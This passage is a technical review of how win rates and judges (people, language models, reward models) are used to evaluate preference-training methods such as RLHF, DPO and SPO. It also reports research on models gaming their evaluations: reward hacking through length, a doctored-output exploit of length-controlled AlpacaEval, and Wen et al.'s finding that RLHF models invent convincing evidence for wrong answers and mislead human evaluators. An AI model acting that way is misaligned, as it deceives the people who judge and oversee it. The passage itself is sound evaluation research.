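These results are hard to assess because the team did not report how many comparisons GPT-4 made. They averaged rewards on this dataset over 280 test prompts. If GPT-4 also made 280 comparisons, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 points, which is enough to distinguish 57.0% from 50% but not DPO's 45.4% win rate against P3O from 50%. GPT-4 also found neither response adequate in about 3% of evaluations, and how the team counted these could change the published win rates by up to about two points.

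A win rate also depends on the judge. When the reward model judged the comparisons between DPO and P3O, DPO won 49.5%, about 4 points more than when GPT-4 judged them. Both methods had used that reward in training, and DPO had moved further from the supervised model in the process, with a KL divergence of 12.0 against 9.8 for P3O.

A win rate also only compares a model's responses with its opponents', so a model can have a high win rate and still give bad answers if its opponents give worse ones. In one of the published examples, a user asks how to make soap at home. P3O's response suggests freezing the ingredients and using deodorants, which is poor advice, but GPT-4 preferred it to the responses from all three other models. DPO's response claims that people can't make soap at home, and the supervised model's is close to gibberish.

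### Why a shared opponent cannot settle the matter

Researchers sometimes compare a new method and RLHF only with the supervised model that both started from. A higher win rate against that model does not guarantee that the new method would beat RLHF in a direct comparison, even if the judge is perfectly consistent.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, the RLHF model gives the best answer on 60, with the new model second and the supervised model last. On the other 40, the RLHF model stops after one sentence and ranks last, with the new model first and the supervised model second. The new model therefore beats the supervised model on all 100 questions, while the RLHF model beats the supervised model on only 60. In a direct comparison, however, the RLHF model beats the new model on 60 questions.

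The conclusion is wrong because a win rate measures how often a model wins, but not on which questions or by how much. The new model beat the supervised model every time, which shows that it is reliably better than a weak opponent, but not how its answers compare with the RLHF model's best ones. The Bradley–Terry model rules out this reversal by assuming that each system has a single strength that applies against every opponent. Comparing the new model directly with the RLHF model would make that assumption unnecessary.

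### Preferences that go round in a circle

Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A group's majority preferences can be intransitive even when each member's preferences are transitive. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is known in the study of voting as the Condorcet paradox.

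A single reward cannot describe such preferences, because A's score would have to be above B's, B's above C's, and C's above A's. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, when neither individual rankings nor majority votes contain ties, a reward model can capture a group's preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. The Bradley–Terry model would give A, B and C equal strengths and predict 50% for every pairing, although the true figure is 67% each time. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes an alternative, the general preference model, which can represent cycles because it scores pairs of outputs rather than each output separately.

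Language models that act as judges also produce cycles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured this on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval. They had GPT-4-Turbo compare outputs from sets of three models, showing each pair in both orders. Its preferences were non-transitive on about 4% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.45% when all three were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, the rate was 21% to 23% whether or not the models were similar. The models compared in tests of preference methods are often similar, since they usually share a starting point.

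Preference cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, can occur on single instructions but mostly disappear when results are averaged across instructions. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found no cycles in the overall results for 20 models when GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair of responses in both orders, and a few when it judged each pair once in a random order. The sizes of the win rates were still not very consistent with one another, and the ranking of the models changed with the baseline, for example when the team used Llama-3-70B or Claude-3-Opus.

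Their remedy was a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other, followed by a Bradley–Terry fit. This raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two models, from 95.0% to 96.4%. That is a modest gain for a lot of extra work, since adding a model to a list of 20 takes about 20 sets of comparisons instead of the one needed with a fixed baseline. A paper on a new training method requires much less work. Four models have only six pairings, and Wu, Zhu and colleagues ran all of them for P3O.

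These results come from older judges, and newer ones may be more consistent, but later research still treats the problem as open. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that an earlier attempt to reduce it with six prompt templates had limited success. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model's cycles may come from a mixture of several consistent rankings. A judge that sometimes prioritizes detail and sometimes brevity would then resemble the three annotators in the Condorcet example. If so, asking the judge more times would give a more stable average, but the average would hide the disagreement.

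### Reporting the best checkpoint

During training, researchers save copies of the model called checkpoints. If they test several and report only the best win rate, that rate will tend to be too high, because the top score is likely to be partly due to chance.

*Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) introduces a method called SPO and uses win rates to compare it with DPO and several related methods. Each method trained a Llama 2 7B model for four epochs, or passes through the data. After each epoch, GPT-4-Turbo compared the model with the supervised model on AlpacaEval 2, and the paper gives the highest of the four win rates for each method. SPO reached 61.63% and DPO 59.16%. The experiment had no PPO baseline, so it cannot show how SPO compares with standard RLHF.

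With 805 instructions, the standard error of a win rate is at most about 1.8 points. If four checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would on average score about one standard error too high, or about 1.8 points. The real error from picking the top checkpoint is probably smaller, because the checkpoints come from the same training run and answer the same instructions. It is too small to explain why SPO and DPO beat the supervised model by 9 points or more.

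SPO's 2.5-point lead over DPO is less certain. Each method's score is the best of four epochs, which inflates both scores, so much of the inflation cancels out in the comparison. But a method whose scores vary more between epochs gains more from this selection. The lead is also only about as large as the uncertainty in the difference between two win rates on this test. SPO's lead is larger, at 5 points, on the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for differences in output length.

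A method tried with more settings also has more chances to get a high win rate by luck. The paper lists three settings each for SPO and DPO and nine for contrastive preference optimization, which still reached only 54.10%. The extra chances therefore do not explain the ranking in this case.

A smaller experiment in the paper used the same approach. A model with 110 million parameters wrote short stories, and GPT-4o compared 1,000 pairs after every 1,000 training steps. The paper reports each method's peak win rate. When the methods learned from full rankings of four stories, SPO reached 68.5% and DPO 67.0%. The paper puts the standard deviation of each estimate at just under 1.5 points, so the 1.5-point gap could easily be due to chance, even before allowing for the choice of the best checkpoint.

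Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and measuring the win rate on another. For P3O, Wu, Zhu and colleagues instead chose the checkpoints with the highest reward. They did not use GPT-4's judgments to make this choice, so it did not directly inflate the GPT-4 win rates. However, the checkpoint with the highest reward may also be the one that most exploits the reward model's mistakes, which could put any of the methods at a disadvantage.

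### What a sound report states

A reader can judge a win rate properly if the report gives:

- the opponent, including the supervised model it started from, its training data and how many settings the researchers tried for it;
- the judge, the instructions it received and whether it saw the outputs in both orders;
- the number of prompts, how the researchers chose them and how many verdicts they collected for each;
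- the numbers of wins, ties and losses, which let readers apply whichever tie rule they prefer;
- a confidence interval that allows for related items, such as segments of the same article;
- the number of training runs for each method, with a separate result for each run;
- the rule for choosing checkpoints and settings, and whether the final test used new prompts;
- a direct comparison with the RLHF baseline, if the researchers claim to have beaten it.

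## Human judges, model judges and the effect of length

People, language models or reward models give the verdicts used to calculate a win rate. These judges see different things and make different mistakes. All can favour long answers, and preference training tends to make answers longer.

### What each judge sees and returns

Zhang and colleagues used all three kinds of judge for OpenGenAlign, whose preference pairs cover long answers, restaurant descriptions and news summaries. The questions come from WebGLM, a dataset that pairs each question with web passages.

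The human judges had studied journalism at college. They compared pairs of responses on four criteria: hallucination (claims that the passages do not support), comprehensiveness, verbosity, and attribution (whether the answer cites the passages). Three judges compared each pair, and the majority decided which response was better.

The language model judge was o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Zhang and colleagues prompted it with the material and the same four criteria, and told it to put more weight on hallucination and comprehensiveness. It compared the responses on each criterion and then named an overall winner. They ran each comparison three times and again took the majority verdict.

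A reward model scores each response without seeing the other, and the response with the higher score wins. The model applies a standard it learned from preference pairs rather than a given list of criteria. In OpenGenAlign, o3 labelled those pairs.

Some language model judges return a probability instead of a choice. The judge in AlpacaEval, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested model's output is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. A win rate of 60% can therefore come from a probability of 1 on 60% of the instructions and 0 on the rest, or from a probability of 0.6 on every instruction.

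### How often judges agree on long answers

Zhang and colleagues found that o3 chose the same winner as the human majority for 77% of WebGLM answer pairs, 83% of restaurant description pairs and 82% of summary pairs. With only 100 pairs per task, the 95% margin of error on the WebGLM figure is about 8 points, so the differences are too small to establish that long answers are harder to judge than the other two kinds of text.

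Reward models also did worse on the questions. Eight existing reward models matched o3's labels on 65% to 70% of WebGLM pairs, although most scored above 90% on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained on their own data reached 80% on WebGLM, 92% on restaurant descriptions and 86% on summaries.

Measurements of agreement between individual people come from other kinds of output. The 72.6% agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' contractors was measured mostly on general instructions. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), different people's verdicts on whether a program was correct had a correlation of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement.

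A majority of three people is more reliable than one person, so the figures of 77% and 72.6% do not show that o3 agrees with people better than people agree with one another. For example, if three annotators each independently pick the better answer 80% of the time, any two of them agree on 68% of pairs, but their majority picks the better answer on 90%.

Random disagreements between a judge and people pull a win rate towards 50%, but a consistent bias can move it a long way in either direction. Suppose that people prefer a new model's answers 60% of the time and the judge agrees with them 77% of the time. If the judge is equally likely to disagree whichever model people preferred, the measured win rate will be about 55%. If every disagreement favours the new model, perhaps because its answers are longer, the measured win rate will be 83%.

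### Position and self-preference

Position bias is a tendency to choose an output because of where it appears in the prompt. For example, a judge might decide 40 of 100 comparisons on merit, preferring the new model in 30 of them, and choose whichever output comes first in the other 60. The new model would then win 90% of the comparisons if its outputs always came first and 30% if they always came second.

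Judging every pair in both orders exposes the problem. The new model now wins 30 pairs in both orders, loses 10 in both, and wins the remaining 60 in only one order. If those 60 count as ties, the win rate is 60% when a tie earns half a win, or 75% when ties are dropped. Judging each pair once, in random order, as AlpacaEval does, also gives about 60% on average and takes half as many judgments, but it adds some chance variation and does not show how many verdicts depended on the order.

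Swapping the order of responses also works during training. In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had a model write several responses to each prompt and compare them in pairs, with no outside judge or human labels. Each response's reward was its share of wins. For each pair, the model gave half of its verdicts with one response first and half with the other first, so that a response did not earn reward just for its place in the prompt.

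A language model may also prefer outputs like its own. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared several models with GPT-4 Turbo, using three judges. Mistral Large won 45.5% of its comparisons when it was the judge, 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was and 28.2% when Claude 3 Opus was. But Mistral Large gave every challenger a higher win rate than the other judges did. It gave the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 28.9%, compared with 19.3% and 16.7% from the other two, so self-preference probably explains only part of the difference.

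Claude 3 Opus shows somewhat clearer signs of self-preference. It gave itself 43.3%, about 3 points more than GPT-4 Turbo gave it, but gave the three other challengers less than GPT-4 Turbo did. It still preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to its own, and all three judges ranked the five models in the same order. Self-preference of this size would matter more in a test of training methods, where the models often have similar scores and the judge may have labelled the training data for one of them.

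### Length bias

Length bias is a tendency to prefer an output because it is longer. Dubois and colleagues measured it by changing only the instruction to the tested model. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers is 50% by definition. The rate rose to 64.3% when they asked it to give as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise while still giving all the necessary information. This 41-point range reflects differences in the style and content of the answers. Some of the preference for longer answers may be deserved, since a concise answer can omit something useful.

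The length-controlled win rate estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. It comes from a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a probability from several factors. With a fixed opponent, Dubois and colleagues' formula for the probability that the judge prefers the tested model on instruction $x$ reduces to

$$q_x = \sigma\Big(a + \phi\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta_x}{s}\Big) + c\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

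Here $a$ is the tested model's general advantage over its opponent. $\Delta_x$ is the length of its answer minus the length of the opponent's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences. The function $\tanh$ flattens out at 1 and −1, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The coefficient $\phi$ is the effect of length on this judge. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the opponent, and $c$ is how strongly that difficulty affects the tested model's chances.

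Dubois and colleagues fit the formula in two stages. They first estimate $\gamma_x$ for every instruction from the results of all the models on the leaderboard. Then, for each model separately, they hold those difficulties fixed and choose the $a$, $\phi$ and $c$ that best predict the judge's verdicts. Finally, they set the length term to zero, leave everything else as fitted, and average the predicted probabilities:

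$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100 \times \text{average of } \sigma(a + c\,\gamma_x)$$

Suppose four instructions are of average difficulty, so $c\,\gamma_x$ is zero, and the fit gives $a = -0.2$ and $\phi = 1$. The table shows the predicted preference for the tested model before and after setting the length term to zero.

| Tested model's answer | $\tanh(\Delta_x/s)$ | Predicted preference | With the length term at zero |
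|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | 0 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| One standard deviation longer | 0.76 | 63.7% | 45.0% |
| One standard deviation longer | 0.76 | 63.7% | 45.0% |
| Two standard deviations longer | 0.96 | 68.2% | 45.0% |
| Average | | 60.2% | 45.0% |

The model appears to win comfortably, but according to the regression it would lose if its answers were no longer than its opponent's. That conclusion relies on the verdicts for answers of similar length, so there would be little direct evidence for it if the model's answers were nearly always much longer.

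The adjustment had large effects on the real leaderboard. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate rose from 22.9% to 41.9% with the concise instruction and fell from 64.3% to 51.6% with the detailed one. A Mistral model trained with DPO, using the best of 16 outputs for each instruction, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. An older GPT-4 model with much shorter answers rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. Together, these last two changes removed the DPO model's 19-point lead over the older GPT-4 model.

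Dubois and colleagues also report that the adjustment raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for that improvement is suggestive (p = 0.07), and Chatbot Arena voters may have a length bias of their own.

Adjusting for length can change a new method's results considerably. Ou and colleagues report raw AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 69.9% for SERL and 59.7% for a version of DPO that generates new outputs during training. The length-controlled rates are 59.9% and 54.1%, so SERL's lead shrinks from about 10 points to about 6. Both methods started from Qwen3-8B, whose own length-controlled rate was 52.4%. The team compared methods in which a model judges itself and did not run an RLHF baseline trained on human preferences.

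### When almost empty outputs score well

Adjusting win rates for length creates a new way to game them. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's outputs to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the opponent's and about the same length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the length-controlled rate rose to 25.9%.

The model lost when its answers were short and won when they were of normal length, so the losses were counted in the regression as an effect of length. The regression was then used to predict how the model would do if its answers were always of normal length, which gave the model credit for answers it had not provided. Dubois and colleagues reduced the effect by penalising large values of $\phi$, so that poor results are attributed to the model first. The doctored outputs still scored 12.2%. A reader who also has the raw win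 rate and the average lengths would spot this attack immediately.

### How much of RLHF's gain came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined what PPO changed in models trained on three sets of preferences. One set was WebGPT Comparisons, with 19,600 human choices between long answers to questions. They started from a supervised Llama model with 7 billion parameters, trained a reward model on the preferences and then ran PPO. The average answer to a WebGPT question grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and the average reward rose by 0.82.

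To separate length from other improvements, the team sorted the answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after PPO within each group. The average gain within groups was 0.02, or about 2% of the total gain. Almost all the increase came from longer answers, which already had higher rewards before PPO. Gains within groups made up 27% of the total for a set of dialogues and 53% for technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the supervised model's answers were already close to the length limit.

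The 2% figure is imprecise because few WebGPT answers from before and after PPO had similar lengths. The team therefore trained another model with a stronger KL penalty, which kept its answers to 120 tokens on average. Its reward rose by only 0.20, and 15% of that gain was within groups of answers with similar lengths, so length still accounted for most of the improvement.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, $1 - |\text{len}(y)/L - 1|$, where $L$ is a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT questions. A 156-token answer earns 1 and a 78-token answer earns 0.5, regardless of content. They compared each trained model with the supervised model on 500 questions, using AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models. The model trained only for length won 56% of comparisons, and the model trained with the learned reward won 58%. Each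 figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

The judge seems to have responded to more than word count. The model trained for length wrote 118 tokens on average, only 18 more than the supervised model. When the team sampled eight answers from the supervised model and kept the longest, the answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only training also reduced the win rate, to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition, so the policy must reach the target length by being more descriptive.

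Their result still raises doubts about claims about human preferences, because a reward with no information about those preferences did as well as one learned from 19,600 of them. The learned reward model was weak. It predicted the preferred WebGPT answer 61.5% of the time, and its scores correlated with length at 0.72. When the team balanced the training pairs so that the longer answer was no more likely to be preferred, accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

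PPO could also produce much shorter answers with little apparent loss. Rescaling the rewards during training cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 to 128 tokens, and the resulting model still won 49% of comparisons with the standard PPO model, as judged by simulated annotators. These were small models from 2023 with a weak reward model, so the proportions may not hold for current systems, but any method that happened to write well at the right length would easily beat an RLHF baseline of this kind.

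### The case for longer answers

Longer answers can be better. In the Scarface example from ASQA, naming both directors takes more words than naming one. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may be a legitimate aim when it adds information.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that length affects the judge mainly through the information a longer answer contains. They divide quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and information mass, which they measure with conditional entropy (how much the text adds given the instruction). GPT-4 Turbo was both the opponent and the judge.

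To test this, the team lengthened answers without adding information by copying each answer three times. A judge that rewarded length for its own sake should have preferred the copies, but the copies lost to the originals more often than they won. Answers that the team filled with broad, unrelated detail also lost. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

Those experiments rule out the crudest form of length bias, but they do not show whether the added information is worth reading. The same model judged every comparison, and entropy does not distinguish a useful fact from an unnecessary one. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a model asked whether a tweet was offensive replied with an essay of several hundred words. GPT-4 preferred the essay to a shorter answer, while people preferred the shorter one.

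The team's remedy, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with one from the opponent in the same length range. They used it to test Tülu 2, a family of open models, at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, with and without DPO. DPO improved the win rate on both AlpacaEval and AdapAlpaca, but by less on AdapAlpaca. Some of the lost gain may have been deserved, since matching lengths also removes credit for useful content that took more words. Reporting both results, along with the average lengths, lets readers judge how much of the extra text they would want.

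### Why the training reward should not be the only judge

If the reward model used in training also evaluates the result, any reward hacking will look like an improvement. In the WebGPT experiment, for example, the researchers could not have seen from the reward alone that the answers' extra length had barely improved them.

Zhang and colleagues checked their trained models with a second judge. They ran PPO twice from each of two instruction-tuned Llama models, once with the OpenGenAlign reward model and once with an existing general reward model, the strongest of the eight they had tested. The OpenGenAlign reward model and o3 then each compared the answers from before and after PPO. The table gives the win rates on 500 WebGLM questions.

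| Starting model | Reward used in PPO | Win rate, OpenGenAlign reward model as judge | Win rate, o3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | OpenGenAlign | 89.6% | 85.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 75.8% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | OpenGenAlign | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | General | 70.8% | 62.6% |

Both judges found large improvements, but by o3's standard the reward model overstated them, giving a higher win rate in every row. If the policies had learned to exploit the OpenGenAlign reward model, the gap between the judges should be wider for the policies trained on it. The gap was wider for the 3B model (11 points against 8) but narrower for the 8B model (4 points against 9), although win rates near 90% leave less room for a gap. The table therefore shows no clear sign of exploitation.

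Agreement between the reward model and o3 is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated judges, because the reward model was trained on o3's choices and o3 judged the final answers by the same four criteria. Any bias in o3, such as a bias toward comprehensive answers, could have passed into the reward model and then into the policy, and o3 would then favor the policy's answers. The 77% agreement between o3 and people was also measured on outputs from other models, before PPO had trained a policy toward o3's preferences. Human comparisons of the final answers would be a better test.

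The experiment also provides limited evidence about RLHF baselines. PPO with the general reward model is a reasonable stand-in for such a baseline, and the OpenGenAlign policies did much better than it did against the shared opponent. But Zhang and colleagues did not report a direct comparison between the two sets of PPO models.

### When human approval rises and correctness does not

Human judges can also mistake a convincing answer for a correct one. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes this more likely by comparing people's verdicts with the truth on tasks with known answers.

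For question answering, they used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. They reduced the options to two, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. They started from Llama 2 7B after supervised fine-tuning and trained it by PPO with two different rewards, one learned from people's evaluations of such arguments and one from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they started from DeepSeek-Coder 7B after supervised fine-tuning and rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate the few simple tests that people tended to write.

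Human evaluators then checked the outputs of each model on 250 questions, without knowing which model had written them. The 35 people who checked the answers saw the full passage and had three minutes for each question. The 10 students who checked the programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Each person reported how confident they were that the output was correct, and the team counted anything above 50% as approval. Each time, the team compared the results with those of the supervised model to see what RLHF changed.

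| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, evaluations of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

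Correctness hardly changed in any of the three settings, so approval rose without a matching improvement in the answers. With the first reward, the evaluators' error rate after RLHF was higher than random guessing would give. The last column covers questions that both models got wrong, about 100 per task, so the standard error of each change is roughly 7 points. Increases of 18 to 24 points are too large to be explained by the choice of questions.

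The evaluators' comments help explain the change. Both the supervised and the RLHF model invented evidence for wrong answers, but the RLHF model's evidence was more convincing and its arguments were less often self-contradictory. Its programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote but failed most of the official ones. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly instead, the models became more accurate, and evaluators' approval of wrong outputs rose much less.

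Wen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested only two tasks, with one level of expertise and one time limit for each, and asked only whether an output was correct. Choosing between two options and giving an argument is also a narrower task than writing a long answer, and both base models are now old.

### Later findings about the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a more serious problem in the code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), they report that the training program cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward models were not given the story at all. The policy therefore could not learn to find the right answer, and the reward models could favour only arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and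 colleagues repeated the training, the policy chose the same letter for about 98% of questions.

They then reran the Chatbot Arena setting with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model. They also had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO, whereas it had fallen slightly in the original experiment. When they kept the new model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the whole story accounts for most of the improvement. Accuracy in that run did not fall as the reward rose, which suggests the original decline also depended on the older model or other details of the set-up.

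The fault was milder in the programming experiment, where it cut short about a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that experiment, but they doubt that truncation explains most of the effect there.

Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They point out that common training software truncates long inputs, and say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because people with little time cannot check a long text either. That fairly describes some human feedback, but their own evaluators had the story, and the original paper presented the training as standard RLHF without mentioning that the reward model was not given the story.

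The critique does not undermine the finding that people approved more wrong answers from Wen and colleagues' models after PPO, but it weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF causes this. A reward model without access to the evidence can reward little except persuasiveness. Much the same problem can arise with long-form questions that come without passages. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study with outputs from the corrected model, so it is unclear how far the effect extends to better-designed training.

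## Long answers trained on human preferences

WebGPT and GopherCite, two early systems trained on human preferences between long answers, quoted their sources with each answer so that judges could see the evidence. A later study, Fine-Grained RLHF, asked people to mark the errors in an answer instead of only choosing the better of two.

### WebGPT and GopherCite

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step the model received the question, part of the current page and a short record of its earlier actions. It then issued one command, such as searching, following a link or quoting a passage. When it stopped browsing, it wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

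The OpenAI team collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the browser and about 21,500 comparisons between model answers, nearly all on ELI5 questions. It trained a supervised model on the demonstrations and a reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons. It then used the reward model for PPO and, separately, for best-of-64 sampling, in which the supervised model writes 64 answers and the reward model picks one.

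People preferred the PPO model's answers to the supervised model's 58% of the time, and the best-of-64 answers 68% of the time. Combining the two methods added little, so the main evaluations used best-of-64 without any reinforcement learning. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, with ties counted as half. These two well-known figures therefore don't directly measure PPO's performance, and neither comparison was against an RLHF baseline. The paper's main text does not give the number of comparisons. Without ties, it would take roughly 270 comparisons to distinguish 56% from 50%.

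Nakano and colleagues also report that carefully tuning the supervised model closed much of the initial gap between it and PPO, so less careful tuning could have exaggerated PPO's advantage.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system built at DeepMind from the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. GopherCite sends the question to Google Search, reads long extracts from the results, and writes an answer followed by a quotation. A constraint on the output ensures that the quotation matches the source word for word.

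Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether its quotation supported it, then chose the better of two answers. The team fine-tuned Gopher on answers that passed both checks, trained a reward model on about 33,000 rated pairs, and optimised the fine-tuned model with a reinforcement-learning algorithm related to PPO. The improved model then generated answers for the next round of rating. The raters and the reward model had the quotation but not the rest of the page, so both could rate an answer highly even if its quotation was taken out of context.

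The team tested the system on 121 ELI5 questions. The table gives the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

| System | Plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| Gopher with example answers in the prompt, quotation found by word overlap | 42.1% |
| Supervised model, one answer | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 46.3% |
| Supervised model, best of 64 | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 16 | 66.9% |

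Choosing among many answers again helped more than reinforcement learning. Each figure has a 90% margin of error of about 7 points, so the 10-point gain from reinforcement learning is uncertain, while the 21-point gain from choosing among 64 answers is fairly certain.

Raters preferred GopherCite's answers to the top Reddit answers 42.9% of the time, compared with 69% for WebGPT, but the two results are not comparable. For GopherCite, Menick and colleagues kept only questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link, which made the human answers better than usual, and they left the citations in the model's answers. The WebGPT team removed citations, hired new judges and gave them minimal instructions. They consider WebGPT's 56% preference rate against answers written by its human demonstrators more meaningful than the 69%, partly because many ELI5 questions receive only a few low-effort answers.

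### Marking errors instead of choosing a winner

A preference between two long answers does not show which parts of either one were good or bad, so Wu, Hu and colleagues collected that information in the Fine-Grained RLHF study. They divided QA-Feedback, their version of ASQA with Wikipedia passages supplied, into 3,853 training, 500 development and 948 test questions. For the policy, they fine-tuned T5-large, which has about 770 million parameters, on human answers to 1,000 of the training questions.

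The team recruited 15 crowdworkers through a qualifying test. For each remaining training question and each development question, a worker read one answer from the supervised model, along with the passages and a human-written answer, and marked three types of error:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, recorded for each sub-sentence (a stretch of text between commas, semicolons or full stops);
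- facts that the passages contradict or do not contain, recorded for each sentence;
- missing information, recorded for the answer as a whole.

Pairs of workers agreed on 83% of sub-sentences, 92% of sentences and 85% of judgments about completeness. These raw percentages include some agreement by chance. Workers found 75% of answers incomplete, so two people guessing at that rate would agree on completeness about 63% of the time.

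The team trained a separate reward model for each type of error. The relevance and factuality models return +1 for a segment without an error and −1 for a segment with one. The completeness model returns a score for the whole answer. PPO then uses a combined reward for each token $a_t$:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\,|\,x, a_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\,|\,x, a_{<t})}$$

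Here $k$ is the type of error, $L_k$ is the number of segments the answer is divided into for that type, and $T_j^k$ is the position of the last token in segment $j$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere, so the model receives each reward at the end of its segment. The weights $w_k$ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. The final term is the usual per-token penalty for drifting from the supervised model.

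The two-film Scarface answer has two sentences and four sub-sentences. Suppose the relevance model marks all four sub-sentences as relevant, the factuality model flags the second sentence for its wrong date, and the completeness score is 0.2. Before the penalty, the rewards are $4 \times 0.3 = 1.2$ for relevance, $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$ for factuality and $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$ for completeness, or 1.26 in total. Correcting the date would raise the total to 2.26. Because the −0.5 is given at the end of the faulty sentence, it provides PPO with much better information about the problem than one low score for the whole answer would.

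The formula also encourages longer answers because it sums the rewards, and each extra sentence that passes both checks adds at least 0.8. But the average length on the development questions rose only from 97 for the supervised model to 102, so the relevance reward and the penalty seem to have limited this effect.

### The preference RLHF baseline

The baseline in this study is better matched than most. The same workers compared pairs of answers, drawn from four that the same supervised model gave to each question. The team trained one overall reward model on the 14,981 pairs without a tie. It then used PPO to train both policies, starting from the supervised model. It searched the same ranges of learning rate, penalty strength and other PPO settings for each, but also tuned the reward weights for the new method. Either kind of feedback took a worker about six minutes per question.

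The baseline's weak point was its reward model, which picked the preferred answer in only 57.2% of pairs. The completeness model was right on 70.9% of its pairs. Wu and colleagues take the difference as support for their view that overall quality is harder to judge than one specific fault. They may be right, but the two models also learned from different kinds of label. People labelled the preference pairs, whereas a program built the completeness pairs by checking which passage sentences each answer covered, using the workers' corrected answers as a guide. A program's rule may be easier for a model to learn than people's preferences.

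The overall preference reward was right 57% of the time, so it gave PPO a weak training signal. The experiment therefore compares detailed feedback with a reward that had largely failed to learn what people preferred. A better reward model might have made the baseline much stronger.

### What each kind of feedback changed

The workers marked errors in answers to 200 test questions. Preference RLHF produced fewer factual errors than the supervised model but more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text. Fine-Grained RLHF did better than preference RLHF on both. The reward models' scores on the full test set follow the same pattern. SFT-Full is the model trained on human answers to all the training questions.

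| System | Sub-sentences passed as relevant | Sentences passed as factual | Completeness score | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 | 48.96 |
| SFT-Full | 50.8% | 75.6% | 0.044 | 49.63 |
| Preference RLHF | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 | 49.84 |
| Fine-Grained RLHF | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 49.93 |

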